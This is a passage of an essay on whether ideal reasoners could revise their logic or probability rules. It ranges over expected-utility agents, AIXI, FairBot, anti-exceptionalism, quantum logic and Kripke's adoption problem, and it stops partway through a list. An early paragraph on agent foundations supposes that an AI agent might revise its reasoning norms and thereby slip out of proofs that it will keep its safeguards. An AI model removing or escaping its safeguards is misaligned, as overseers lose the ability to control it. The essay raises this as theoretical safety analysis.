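# Should the logic and probability rules of ideal reasoners be open to revision?

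## What models of ideal reasoners hold fixed

Philosophers and computer scientists often study reasoning by describing an ideal reasoner, one that makes no mistakes and draws the right conclusions from its evidence. Such a model needs inferential norms, which are rules for how beliefs should follow from, fit with or change in response to other beliefs and evidence. Nearly every model uses classical logic, the standard logic in which every sentence is either true or false and never both, to determine what follows from what. Models usually use probability theory for degrees of confidence. The reasoner's beliefs about the world change as evidence comes in, but the norms stay as the designer wrote them.

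Philosophers of logic are less sure that these norms can't be revised. Martin (2025), in *The Epistemology of Logic*, describes how rivals to classical logic have multiplied over sixty years, some built to handle paradoxes and others to handle vague words or the nature of mathematical inquiry. Many philosophers now accept anti-exceptionalism, the view that people justify and revise logical theories much as they do scientific ones. If they are right, a model that has classical logic built in rests on an assumption that a good reasoner might give up.

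Whether an ideal reasoner could revise its rules of logic or probability matters to agent foundations, the study of what an ideal or highly capable agent would be like. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, drew up a programme for the field in 2014. Because researchers knew little about how such systems would work, MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* concentrates on concepts and theory that could help engineers later. Demski's *Understanding Trust* adds that a safe design must stay safe, so a capable system should have no motive to modify or remove its safeguards. Suppose a designer proves that an agent will keep some safeguard, and the proof assumes that the agent reasons classically and updates its probabilities in the textbook way. If the agent could find good reason to stop doing either,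 the proof would apply only until it stopped.

### Three models and their fixed parts

The most familiar ideal agent is the expected-utility maximizer, which Levine (2026) describes in its usual form in *Math for AI Safety*. The agent has a world-model, which gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world and the probability that an action will lead from one state to another. It also has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the world might now be in, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. It picks the policy with the highest probability-weighted average utility. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supports this model. It shows that an agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function if it can compare any two lotteries, has no cycles in its preferences, and meets two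 further conditions on how its preferences behave when probabilities are mixed or slightly changed.

The agent's degrees of belief, or credences, must obey the probability axioms: no credence is below 0, every logical truth has credence 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B.

A standard defence of these axioms uses bets. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. By those credences, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. Anyone who buys both pays $1.20 and collects one dollar, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's credences but together certain to lose money. Credences that allow no Dutch book are coherent. The argument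 relies on classical logic when it assumes that exactly one of the two tickets will pay, and a different logic can change which bets are certain to lose.

When an agent receives evidence E, it conditionalizes, which means its new credence in a claim A is its earlier credence in "A and E" divided by its earlier credence in E. Levine's example is a pizza-delivery drone that may have a bad map. To add some numbers, suppose the drone has credence 0.8 that it is over a driveway and 0.2 that it is over a highway. Its world-model gives a 0.1 chance that the camera reports fast traffic over a driveway and a 0.9 chance over a highway. If the camera reports fast traffic, the drone's credence in "highway" rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. In Levine's phrase, "only the belief moves", and no observation in this model can change the 0.1 and 0.9.

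Levine calls this separation somewhat unrealistic, since real agents also revise their world-models, and mentions a workaround. An agent unsure how the world responds to its actions can treat the unknown quantities as part of the hidden state and learn about them by the same rule. The agent still cannot use evidence to revise the range of possible values, the probability axioms or conditionalization itself.

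The axioms also assume logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. It must give credence 1 to every logical truth, however long the shortest proof. Levine considers the assumption of unbounded computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious model, meant to work without a hand-made world-model. It is a predictor that considers, roughly, every hypothesis a computer program could express. A hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long gets a starting weight of about 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor then updates these weights by conditionalization. AIXI is an agent that adds planning to such a predictor. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine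 intelligence and lists its core assumptions as a computable environment, Solomonoff's starting weights, and a chosen time horizon or way of discounting later rewards.

This model fixes very little about the world. Its hypotheses include worlds with other intelligent beings, so the predictor could learn to forecast the papers of a logician who rejects classical logic. It would still not reason as that logician does, because its hypotheses are programs that generate observations, and none of them is the claim that conditionalization is a mistake.

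The predictor's prior is fixed too. It depends on program length, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) explicitly defines as length on one particular universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The choice of machine can do lasting damage to an agent that acts, although theorists often treat it as harmless because any such machine can imitate any other with a translating program of fixed size. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites results showing that with a badly chosen prior, AIXI never comes to act optimally. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is not itself computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains AIXI.

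The remaining model acts on proofs. FairBot, a program that Levine discusses, plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both would gain if both cooperated. FairBot can read the other player's source code. It cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, that the other player will cooperate with it. Replacing "the other player cooperates" with "this action achieves the goal" gives a general design for an agent that acts only when it has a proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study related agents that must approve the construction of successors very like themselves.

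Such an agent proves more theorems over time, but its axioms and rules of proof do not change, and the guarantees depend on them. FairBot never cooperates with a player that defects against it, provided that Peano Arithmetic proves only truths about what the programs do. LessWrong's wiki entry *Tiling Agents* describes trust between an agent and its successors in the same terms: the agent can prove that its successors' conclusions will be true, assuming that they all share the same axioms.

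### Entailment, contradiction and the liar

To see how a change of logic would affect these agents, we need a definition of entailment that does not favour any one logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives a definition that goes back to the logicians Beall and Restall, on which some sentences entail A if A is true in every case in which all of them are true. Logics differ over what counts as a case. We can make this difference precise with valuations, which are assignments of values to sentences that each represent one way things could be according to a logic.

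A classical valuation makes every sentence either true or false, but not both. Intuitionistic logic is weaker than classical logic and does not assume "A or not-A" for every sentence A. Its cases are like stages in an investigation, and at a stage where nothing has yet settled A, neither A nor not-A need hold. So intuitionists, unlike classical logicians, do not infer A from not-not-A. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not entail every sentence. Many such logics allow valuations on which a sentence is both true and false.

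In classical logic, a contradiction entails every sentence, and the derivation takes only a few steps. Let B be any sentence.

1. A and not-A. (assumption)
2. A. (from 1)
3. A or B. (from 2)
4. Not-A. (from 1)
5. B. (from 3 and 4, since one of the two holds and it is not A)

Logicians call this "explosion", and intuitionists accept it too. Paraconsistent logicians most often reject the move to line 5. If A is both true and false, and B is only false, then the premise "A or B" is true because A is true, and the premise "not-A" is true because A is false, but the conclusion B is false.

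Explosion is especially dangerous for an agent that acts on proofs. If FairBot's axioms contained a contradiction, it could prove that any opponent would cooperate, so it would cooperate with every defector.

Contradictions can also arise without any false belief about the world. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". Most people use two rules for the word "true" without noticing: from "p is true" infer p, and from p infer "p is true". Suppose L is true. Then, by the first rule, L is not true. This contradicts the supposition, so L is not true. But "L is not true" is L itself, so by the second rule L is true. This is the liar paradox, and with explosion it yields a proof of anything. The derivation never uses "A or not-A", so switching to intuitionistic logic does not avoid the paradox.

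Blocking explosion is not enough either, because Curry's paradox, a relative of the liar, needs no negation. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa exists". Suppose C is true. Then if C is true, Santa exists, so Santa exists. We have now shown that if C is true, then Santa exists. This conditional is C itself, so C is true, and therefore Santa exists. To avoid this conclusion, a reasoner has to give up a rule for truth or a rule for "if". Hofweber (2021), in *The unrevisability of logic*, finds it hard at the outset to justify blaming the rules for truth, because they seem just as compelling as the rules for "not" and "or".

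### Four meanings of "revising logic"

People who disagree about whether logic can be revised are sometimes talking about different changes.

One kind of revision is a change of theory. A logician may stop believing that "A or not-A" holds in general and defend a different account of what follows from what. Hofweber compares this with physics, where we can accept a new theory of the laws of nature but cannot change the laws. A theory of logic can also come long after the practice it describes. Martin points out that skilled mathematicians reasoned in accordance with classical principles before Frege, Russell and Whitehead worked out what those principles were, much as an English speaker can hear that "the black huge dog" is wrong without knowing the rule.

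The way someone actually infers can change without involving a theory at all, for example through brainwashing. A person's habits of inference can also conflict with the theory they accept. Someone may sincerely endorse intuitionistic logic, which doesn't generally allow inferring p from not-not-p, and still make that inference out of habit.

These models also hold fixed the norms a reasoner answers to. In Hofweber's example, a person replaces the classical concept of negation with the intuitionistic one. Before the switch, it was a mistake to accept not-not-p while refusing to accept p. Afterward, the person can accept not-not-p and leave p open without making a mistake. Hofweber counts a logic as a person's own when the person reasons by it and endorses it on reflection. He asks whether exchanging that logic for another could be rational by the person's own standards.

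Last, a reasoner may be unsure of a theorem. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that reasoning alone could settle, such as a distant digit of pi. Someone who has not computed the digit might give each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1, then compute it and become certain. This changes their credences but not their logic. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose changing credences in sentences cannot be exploited without limit by any efficient betting strategy. It models this kind of learning but does not show how to choose between logics, since computing digits cannot settle whether not-not-A entails A.

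The standard expected-utility maximizer cannot make even this last and mildest change, because it is logically omniscient. An agent like FairBot can make it in a crude form, since it has proved some statements and not yet proved others.

### Harman's objection

A change of norms makes sense only if logic supplies norms for reasoning, and Gilbert Harman doubted that it does. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman 1984) starts from the observation that reasoning, unlike proof, is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, and that it removes beliefs as well as adding them. Entailment is a relation between sentences and has nothing in particular to do with belief.

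Modus ponens is the principle that p and "if p then q" together entail q. Suppose I believe that if Ann's car is outside the museum then Ann is inside, and I see the car there. It follows that Ann is in the museum. Then Ann rings from a concert across town. I should give up the conditional rather than believe that she is in the museum. The entailment still holds, but logic does not determine which belief I should drop.

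People also shouldn't try to believe everything their beliefs entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly", which follows from the true belief that I am wearing blue socks but isn't worth storing in memory. People couldn't work out some consequences even if they tried, such as a theorem of arithmetic whose shortest proof has more steps than the visible universe has protons.

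Harman finds exceptions even to the rule "Avoid inconsistency!" A person who has no time to solve the liar paradox may do best to accept the contradiction and keep it isolated. Someone who knows they are fallible should also believe that at least one of their beliefs is false, which means their beliefs cannot all be true. Philosophers call this second case the preface paradox, after the author who stands by every claim in a book but admits in the preface that it must contain errors.

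The usual reply to Harman's first two complaints is to replace the principle "if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion" with "you ought not to believe the premises and also disbelieve the conclusion", to which they do not apply. The second principle forbids a combination and leaves open how to avoid it. I can comply by dropping my belief about Ann's car, and I need no view about socks and pigs. Hofweber accepts a modest link of this kind between logic and reasoning and argues that the question of revision needs nothing stronger. Only someone who holds that logic and reasoning have nothing to do with each other can dismiss the question outright. Harman did not go that far in 1984. He felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning, though he could not say what.

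This reply doesn't resolve the preface paradox, because the author does seem to hold a forbidden combination of beliefs and to be right to hold it. Hartry Field's version of the principle handles the paradox by using credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it says that if n premises entail a conclusion, the credence in the conclusion should be at least the sum of the credences in the premises minus (n − 1). With ten premises at 0.99 each, the credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.9. With three hundred, the minimum is −2, which any credence satisfies, so the author may be confident of every page and still doubt the book as a whole.

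Field's principle also shows what changing the norms would mean for a reasoner's credences. A classical reasoner must have at least as much credence in A as in not-not-A, but an intuitionist need not. The difference is larger for someone who, because of a paradox, has credence 0.9 in both A and not-A. If contradictions entail everything, that person must have credence of at least 0.8 in every sentence, including "Santa exists", whereas a paraconsistent logic does not require this.

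Niko Kolodny takes a more sceptical position, denying that consistency is a requirement in its own right. On his view, believing both p and not-p is wrong because the evidence cannot support both. I doubt that this would make the choice of logic irrelevant. According to the encyclopedia, if A entails B, then evidence for A should count as evidence for B, so a dispute about entailment becomes a dispute about what the evidence supports.

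Several of Harman's points concern agents with limited memory and time, and an agent with unlimited computing power can ignore them. The point about Ann's car still applies to such an agent, because the fact that its beliefs conflict does not determine which of them it should give up. The expected-utility maximizer decides this by conditionalization, a rule that is not part of the probability axioms. A reasoner could therefore revise its updating rule without changing the axioms, or revise the logic underlying the axioms and still update by conditionalization.

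## How evidence could count against a logic

To have good reason to change its logic, a reasoner would need evidence that bears on logic, and for a long time most philosophers thought there could be none. Martin and Hjortland (2024) set out this older view in *Anti‐Exceptionalism about Logic (Part I)*. On the older view, no observation shows directly that a rule of inference is valid, and inferring its validity from observations would itself require rules of inference. Knowledge of logic must therefore depend on neither experience nor argument. Rationalists attributed it to a kind of intellectual insight. Others thought that anyone who understands words such as "not" and "or" can see from their meanings alone that the basic laws of logic hold.

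W. V. Quine rejected both accounts in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He saw no scientific support for a faculty of insight, and he thought nobody had explained "true by meaning" without circular reasoning. He proposed instead that evidence tests our beliefs in groups. In Martin and Hjortland's example, we believe that Napoleon was poisoned on St Helena, and that if he was poisoned, his hair contains a high level of arsenic. A laboratory then finds a normal level. We could give up either belief, but we also used modus ponens to derive the failed prediction from them, so in principle we could give that up instead.

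Nobody would give up modus ponens because of ordinary evidence such as a hair sample. Quine explained this by saying that many other beliefs depend on it, and that we should disturb our beliefs as little as the evidence allows. He thought we could change our logic, but that doing so would disrupt a lot and "the returns had better be good". In his view, the laws of logic are supported by the success of the sciences that use them, and we don't learn them one at a time from experience. John Stuart Mill had defended a view like that, and Gottlob Frege objected that on Mill's account of arithmetic, every separate sum would need its own confirming observation.

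Quine held that we should choose between logics much as scientists choose between theories, and that only the kinds of evidence natural science accepts can count. Timothy Williamson later coined the name anti-exceptionalism for views of this kind, and *Anti-exceptionalism about logic* (Hjortland 2016) gave a much-quoted statement of the view for logic. Martin and Hjortland point out that most current defenders keep Quine's claim about method and drop his claim about evidence. Graham Priest counts our intuitions about everyday arguments as data, Williamson allows anything we know as evidence, and Gillian Russell accepts the method but rejects Quine's naturalism about logic. Penelope Maddy, who is closer to Quine, holds that logic describes structural features of the world to which evolution has made us sensitive, but she gives no detailed account of how to choose between logical theories.

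### What logicians treat as data

*Logical Disputes and the a Priori* (Priest 2016) treats judgements about particular arguments in ordinary language as the data that a logic should fit. For example, it seems right to infer that John is in Italy from "John is in Rome" and "If John is in Rome he is in Italy", but wrong to infer that he is not in Italy from the same conditional and "John is not in Rome". A logic that reversed these judgements would fit the data badly.

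Such judgements can be mistaken. Most people accept the inference from "Mary is taller than John" and "John is taller than Betty" to "Mary is taller than Betty". Standard logic does not count it as valid, because it depends on the meaning of "taller". A logician can explain the error by saying we silently add an obvious premise about how "taller than" works. Priest thinks a theory may overrule a judgement, preferably with an independent explanation of this kind. He also sets aside plain slips, such as the errors people make in the Wason card test, where they choose which cards to turn over to check an "if" statement. People admit those errors once someone points them out, without learning any logical theory.

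Judgements about general forms of argument are even less secure. The step from "if A then C" to "if A and B then C" may fail, although it sounds safe. It may be true that if we go to the station we can catch a train to London, but false that if we go to the station and there is a strike we can catch one. Even modus ponens has awkward cases. Eliza is a child on day 1, and if she is a child on one day, she is a child on the next. Applying modus ponens about a hundred thousand times leads to the conclusion that she is still a child at the age of 273.

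*Evidence in logic*, by Martin and Hjortland, adds other kinds of evidence. Logicians on all sides accept that a theory has to deal somehow with the liar paradox. Judgements about language also count as evidence. Classical logic treats "if A then B" as true whenever A is false, so it counts as true the sentence "If there are no planets anywhere, the solar system has at least eight planets", which few English speakers would accept. Intuitionists argue from the nature of mathematics. If mathematical objects are mental constructions, as L. E. J. Brouwer thought, then a mathematical claim that nobody can prove or refute need not be either true or false.

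Fit with the data rarely determines which logic to choose, so anti-exceptionalists also weigh theoretical virtues such as strength (how much a logic lets us derive), simplicity (how well it avoids complications and special exceptions) and unity (how many cases it covers with the same principles). Philosophers call this method abduction, or inference to the best explanation, and abductivism is the view that we should choose logics by it. Some of the virtues are hard to measure. Hjortland notes that certain non-classical logics have fewer rules than classical logic but more models, and asks whether that makes them simpler or more complex. Williamson (2022), in *Is Logic about Validity?*, concedes that a robust definition of simplicity is hard to find, but argues that without some standard of simplicity we could hardly explain what is wrong with a wildly ad hoc hypothesis.

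Martin (2025), in *Anti‐Exceptionalism About Logic (Part II)*, treats abductivism and logical predictivism as the two leading accounts of how people choose a logic. In *Logical Predictivism*, Martin and Hjortland (2020) introduce the second account, which holds that logics earn support by making successful predictions as well as by explaining. Suppose a logician proposes that in mathematics not-not-A entails A. If the proposal is right, mathematicians should generally accept proofs that take this step, which the logician can check. Martin defends predictivism as a description of how logicians work. It suits a logician who wants to describe good mathematical practice better than one who wants to reform it, because an intuitionist can agree that mathematicians accept these proofs and still think they shouldn't.

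### Putnam's quantum logic

The best-known attempt to revise logic on empirical grounds comes from physics. Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic for quantum mechanics in 1936, and in 1969 Hilary Putnam argued that it should replace classical logic everywhere. Their logic omits the distributive law, the rule that "A and (B or C)" entails "(A and B) or (A and C)".

A single spin-half particle, such as an electron, shows why. Measuring its spin along any direction gives one of two results, up or down. Let p be the proposition that its spin is up along the x direction, q that it is up along z, and r that it is down along z.

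Quantum mechanics represents the particle's state by an arrow from a fixed point, the origin. For this example we can draw the arrows on a flat sheet. The arrows for q lie along a horizontal line through the origin, those for r along a vertical line, and those for p along the diagonal between them. In quantum logic, "A and B" contains the arrows that A and B share, and "A or B" contains every arrow made by adding an arrow from A to an arrow from B.

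1. Any arrow on the sheet is the sum of a horizontal arrow and a vertical one, so "q or r" is the whole sheet and holds in every state.
2. The diagonal lies within the sheet, so "p and (q or r)" is the diagonal, which is p.
3. The diagonal meets the horizontal line only at the origin. An arrow of no length represents no state, so "p and q" is the impossible proposition.
4. For the same reason, "p and r" is the impossible proposition.
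5. Adding nothing to nothing gives nothing, so "(p and q) or (p and r)" is also impossible.

By the distributive law, the proposition in line 2 should entail the one in line 5. But an experimenter can easily prepare a particle for which p is true, and no particle can make an impossible proposition true.

Putnam compared giving up the distributive law to giving up Euclid's account of space, as physicists did after Einstein. He also thought it would remove much of the mystery from quantum mechanics. When electrons pass through a barrier with two slits, the number that reach a given spot is not the sum of the numbers that reach it when each slit is open alone. To derive the sum, we use the distributive law to infer from "the electron went through slit 1 or slit 2, and it hit this spot" that "it went through slit 1 and hit this spot, or it went through slit 2 and hit this spot". If we reject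 the law, Putnam argued, we can say that every electron goes through one slit or the other without predicting the wrong pattern.

Quine took the proposal seriously because it rested so directly on physics. According to Martin and Hjortland, he still declined it because he thought classical logic was too simple and familiar to give up for this gain.

Few philosophers now defend Putnam's version. One difficulty is that a classical logician can describe the spin-half particle without giving up the distributive law. Suppose q means that a measurement along z is certain to give "up", and r that it is certain to give "down". When p is true, neither result is certain, so q and r are both false. In the ordinary sense of "or", "q or r" is then false too, even though the measurement is certain to give one result or the other. Suppose instead that q means the particle has spin up along z whether or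 not anyone measures it. Then "p and q" may be true of some particles, even if nobody can prepare or identify one. The distributive law holds on both readings. It fails only when "or" stands for the geometrical operation of adding arrows, and there is no obvious reason to think "or" meant that all along.

Putnam also wanted particles to have definite values for all their properties at all times, and a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967 makes this very hard to maintain. The theorem applies to spaces of three or more dimensions, so we need a spin-one particle to illustrate it rather than a spin-half one. If we measure the square of the particle's spin along three perpendicular directions, quantum mechanics predicts that two results will be 1 and the other will be 0. Suppose the particle already has a value for every direction, and that this value doesn't depend on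 which other directions we measure with it. Then it must be possible to label every direction 0 or 1 so that each set of three perpendicular directions has exactly one 0. Kochen and Specker found 117 directions for which no such labelling exists.

A quantum logician can answer that "the value is 0 or the value is 1" may be true of each direction even when neither half is true. This answer keeps the wording of Putnam's claim that the particle has a definite value but gives up most of what made the claim attractive. Other accounts of quantum mechanics, including David Bohm's theory and Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory, reproduced the same experimental results with classical logic. Quantum logic also did not explain why a measurement has a single definite result, and Saul Kripke argued that nobody could adopt a new logic in the way Putnam imagined. Putnam eventually gave up the proposal.

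Apart from Kripke's, most of these objections are of a kind Quine would recognize. Quantum logic required a drastic change and explained less than its defenders had hoped, while less drastic explanations were available. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that experiment could never give us reason to change logic.

### How one method leads to two logics

The most prominent current dispute among anti-exceptionalists is about paradoxes more than physics. Priest favours a paraconsistent logic called LP, in which the liar sentence is both true and false. This lets him keep the natural rules for the word "true", but he has to give up the last step of the explosion argument, from "A or B" and "not-A" to B. Modus ponens also fails if "if A then B" is defined as "not-A or B", as it is in classical logic, so Priest has to add another kind of conditional. Williamson keeps classical logic and restricts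 the rules for "true" instead.

Priest (2024), in *Reflections on Williamson on Logic and Validity*, and Williamson (2024), in the reply, *Reflections on Priest's Reflections*, both endorse abduction as the way to decide between these options. They appeal to much the same virtues and disagree mostly about strength.

Williamson thinks that logic consists of very general truths about the world, such as that every state of affairs either obtains or doesn't. A logician who gives up this law without replacing it tells us less about the world. So does one who says only that the law has exceptions, much as someone who says only that Einstein was wrong tells us far less about motion than Einstein did. A stronger logic also lets scientists draw more predictions from their theories, which gives them more chances to find evidence for those theories. But a theory can be too strong. A classical theory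 that contains a contradiction entails everything, and Williamson objects that such a theory conflicts with all our evidence.

Priest replies that classical logic does not settle more questions, since any logic counts every inference as either valid or invalid. He adds that more results are not always better. One account of evolution does not beat another because it implies that there are more species, and some of the additional classical results look false, such as the one about planets. Priest also thinks a paraconsistent logician can recover classical reasoning about any subject that contains no contradictions, by adding explosion as a special rule for that subject. On this view, the paraconsistent logician can study every situation that a classical logician can, and some inconsistent ones as well.

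Williamson answers that verdicts about validity concern arguments, and that we should compare logics by what they imply about the world. He objects that the recovery strategy would also let us delete a law from a theory in physics, put it back whenever we needed it, and call the reduced theory stronger by Priest's standard. The strategy is also ad hoc unless we have an independent way to tell which subjects are free of contradictions.

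Williamson seems to be right that being able to borrow a principle when it is useful is different from being committed to it. But this does not show that classical logic is better overall, because Priest can grant that it is stronger and deny that the extra strength is worth having. Priest points out that Williamson himself prefers stronger theories only when other things are equal.

Williamson and Priest also disagree about the historical evidence. Williamson argues that mathematicians relied on the rules of classical logic for millennia before anyone wrote them down, and he considers this an impressive record of success. Priest cites the early calculus, which treated infinitely small quantities in contradictory ways and still produced correct results. Williamson thinks its users were probably just hoping that somebody would resolve the difficulty, as scientists often do with an anomaly.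 If so, the episode gives little support to a paraconsistent logic.

Hjortland traces the dispute to different ideas of what a logical theory is about. He argues that Williamson's case for classical logic loses its force if we deny that a logic is a set of generalizations about the world. In *Limits of Abductivism about Logic*, Hlobil objects more broadly that people with different conceptions of logic won't agree on what the data are. Classical logic allows us to infer "Either I have a sister or I don't" from "It is raining". For someone who thinks that logic describes good reasoning, this counts against classical logic, because it would be strange to reason that way. Others think that logic describes which combinations of assertions and denials are incoherent. They find it incoherent to deny that I either have a sister or don't, whatever else I assert, so for them the example supports classical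 logic. Abduction cannot settle the dispute until the two sides agree about what a logic is supposed to explain.

### Weighing the virtues

Priest describes the choice between logics with a simple formula. Each theory T receives a score μ between −10 and 10 on each criterion, and each criterion has a weight w that reflects its importance. The theory's total is

ρ(T) = w₁μ₁(T) + w₂μ₂(T) + … + wₙμₙ(T).

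The rational choice is the theory with the highest total among those under consideration. If two theories tie, the choice between them is indeterminate. Priest offers this sum as an idealized account of what people are arguing about, and does not suggest that anyone calculates it. The result can change when someone discovers a new theory, a new datum or a hidden inconsistency.

The scores and weights in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

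| Criterion | Classical logic | Paraconsistent logic | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fit with the data | 3 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Strength | 9 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Simplicity | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Unity | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total with weights A** | **155** | **138** | | |
| **Total with weights B** | **120** | **147** | | |

With weights A, classical logic gets 5×3 + 8×9 + 6×8 + 4×5 = 155 and wins by 17 points. With weights B and the same scores, the paraconsistent logic wins by 27 points. Changing just one of weights A is enough to reverse the result. If the weight of fit rises from 5 to 9, the paraconsistent logic wins by 170 to 167.

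The scores can be as controversial as the weights. Suppose someone accepts weights A but agrees with Priest that paraconsistent logicians can recover most of classical reasoning, and so raises the paraconsistent logic's score for strength from 5 to 8. The paraconsistent logic then wins by 162 to 155. The dispute between Priest and Williamson seems to be more about scores than weights, since much of it concerns what should count as strength.

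Priest suggests using the same method to choose the weights. If people disagree about how much consistency matters, they can compare theories about its proper weight without using consistency as a criterion. But that comparison requires weights for the other criteria, so two reasoners who start with different weights could follow Priest's method without error and still disagree, unless they share enough judgements to reach agreement.

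### Changing the logic or changing the subject

Quine later raised a difficulty for revision. Suppose a logician accepts both A and not-A and doesn't infer everything from them. Quine thought we should conclude that this person uses "not" in a new sense, and so hasn't shown that the classical law is false. The usual summary is "change of logic, change of subject." Michael Dummett and Susan Haack thought Quine had therefore abandoned his earlier view that logic can be revised, though Priest reads him as having kept it.

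Priest answers that a theory can change without changing what it describes. Logicians can revise their theory of what "not" means while the word keeps its meaning, because speakers can use a word competently and still have a false theory of it. Williamson thinks that intuitionists are wrong, but he believes that many of them deny the same law that he accepts.

This reply works well for the dispute about the liar, where both sides offer theories of words that people already use. It works less well for quantum logic, because Birkhoff and von Neumann's "or" has an exact geometrical definition that differs from its ordinary meaning. Even where Quine is right, a reasoner still has to choose which concept to reason with. If classical and paraconsistent negation are different concepts, for example, the considerations about strength and paradox are still relevant to choosing between them.

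### Whether the thesis is clear enough to assess

In *Logic is Not Science*, Hlobil doubts that anti-exceptionalism is yet a definite claim. Its defenders say that logic resembles science but disagree about what plays the role of observation. Candidates include intuitions about arguments, general facts about the world and the judgements of mathematicians. They also haven't explained what scientific method is. If it only means preferring theories that solve puzzles and fit with other things we know, almost every intellectual discipline uses it, and the claim is trivial.

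Hlobil's remedy is to ask whether the method of logic is more like that of the empirical sciences or that of mathematics and philosophy, and he thinks it is more like the latter. As pure mathematics, different logics are not rivals, just as a theory of groups in which the order of operations never matters does not compete with a theory of groups in which it sometimes does. Logics compete only in the philosophical part of the subject, where researchers do not usually collect data in a separate stage and then test their hypotheses on it, and have no agreed way to end their oldest disputes.

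Anti-exceptionalists can partly answer the charge of vagueness. Martin and Hjortland's separation of method from evidence makes the thesis more precise, and predictivism gives a more exact account of how a test would go. Ferrari and Carrara, in *Logic and Science*, still find most of the literature vague about what should count as logic and what should count as science. Hlobil's objection concerns how logical theories are revised, not whether they can be, and he remarks that hardly any philosopher now thinks they are beyond revision. If logic is like philosophy in this respect, reasoners may have good arguments for changing their logic but no procedure that would lead them all to the same one.

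### Which logic does the testing

To test a logic, we need to know what follows from it, and working that out requires a logic. Martin and Hjortland discuss a version of this objection by Stewart Shapiro. Quine tells us to replace the old logic with a new one and examine the consequences. Shapiro asks which logic we should use to find them. If we use a higher logic that is open to revision, we will need another logic to assess that one, and so on. If the higher logic is not open to revision, Quine was wrong to say that everything is.

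The choice of logic can affect the result. In the liar argument, we conclude that the liar sentence is not true because supposing it true leads to a contradiction. A reasoner who thought some sentences are neither true nor false would not accept this step, and so would not derive the paradox this way.

Priest replies that we should use the logic we already have. Any use of logic would beg the question if we were trying to justify logic from nothing, but no actual reasoner starts from nothing. The evaluation needs only elementary arithmetic and some finite reasoning, which Priest hopes rival logicians will accept. Each theory may also use its own logic to explain its notions of truth and validity. This seems a good answer to the charge of infinite regress, because the reasoner begins from a definite logic and can later revise it, though this does not guarantee that the revision will last.

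After changing its logic, a reasoner has to repeat the evaluation using the new one, and may get a different result. In the worst case Priest considers, an evaluation using either of two logics favors the other, so the reasoner switches back and forth between them. He knows of no historical example, but he thinks such a loop would be evidence that something is wrong with both theories and a reason to look for another, though the method provides no way to find one. Hlobil mentions a further worry, raised by Jack Woods, that some parts of logic may be so involved in the argument for revision that giving them up would undermine that argument.

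## Whether a reasoner can reason its way to a new logic

A reasoner that compares its logic with a rival and concludes that the rival is better must still start reasoning by the new rules, and believing that a rule is correct is different from using it. Priest treats this step as simple, saying that we find the best theory of reasoning and bring our practice into line with it. *The Question of Logic* (Kripke 2024), based on a lecture Saul Kripke gave in 1974, denies that reasoners can choose a logic in this way. Romina Birman, who earlier published as Romina Padró, named this difficulty the adoption problem.

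### Carroll's tortoise and Kripke's raven

The argument goes back to a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but does not accept the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles persuades it to accept a further statement, C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. Achilles adds D, "If A, B and C are true, Z must be true", with the same result. The tortoise lacks the practice of moving from premises to a conclusion, and adding more premises does not supply it.

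Quine used the dialogue against conventionalism, the view that the laws of logic are true because we have agreed to treat them as true. There are infinitely many logical truths, so the agreements would have to be general, and we would need logic to apply a general agreement to a particular case. In *How to adopt a logic*, Cohnitz and Nicolai describe how Kripke turned this argument against Quine. If the laws of logic are hypotheses, as Quine later held, someone has to derive consequences from them, and that also takes logic.

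Kripke's example is a man, whom later writers call Harry, who does not use universal instantiation. This rule lets us infer an instance, such as "This raven is black", from a universal statement, such as "All ravens are black". Harry believes that all ravens are black and knows there is a raven in a dark room, but he does not conclude that it is black. We tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes it because he trusts us. To use this belief, he would have to reason as follows.

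1. Every universal statement implies each of its instances. (what we told him)
2. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement. (he agrees)
3. So "All ravens are black" implies each of its instances. (from 1 and 2)
4. "This raven is black" is one of its instances. (he agrees)
5. So "All ravens are black" implies "This raven is black". (from 3 and 4)

Line 3 applies a claim about every universal statement to one of them. This step uses universal instantiation, the rule Harry does not have, so he never gets past line 2. A second general principle about how to apply the first would leave him in the same position.

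The claim is that no argument leads from Harry's beliefs to the conclusion by rules he can already use. Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) stress in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* that this is not a prediction about psychology. Hearing the principle might still cause Harry to start making the inference, just as a pill or a blow to the head might. In Birman's formulation, people can't adopt such a rule unless they already infer by it, in which case they don't need to.

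Fairbank and Hlobil restate the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

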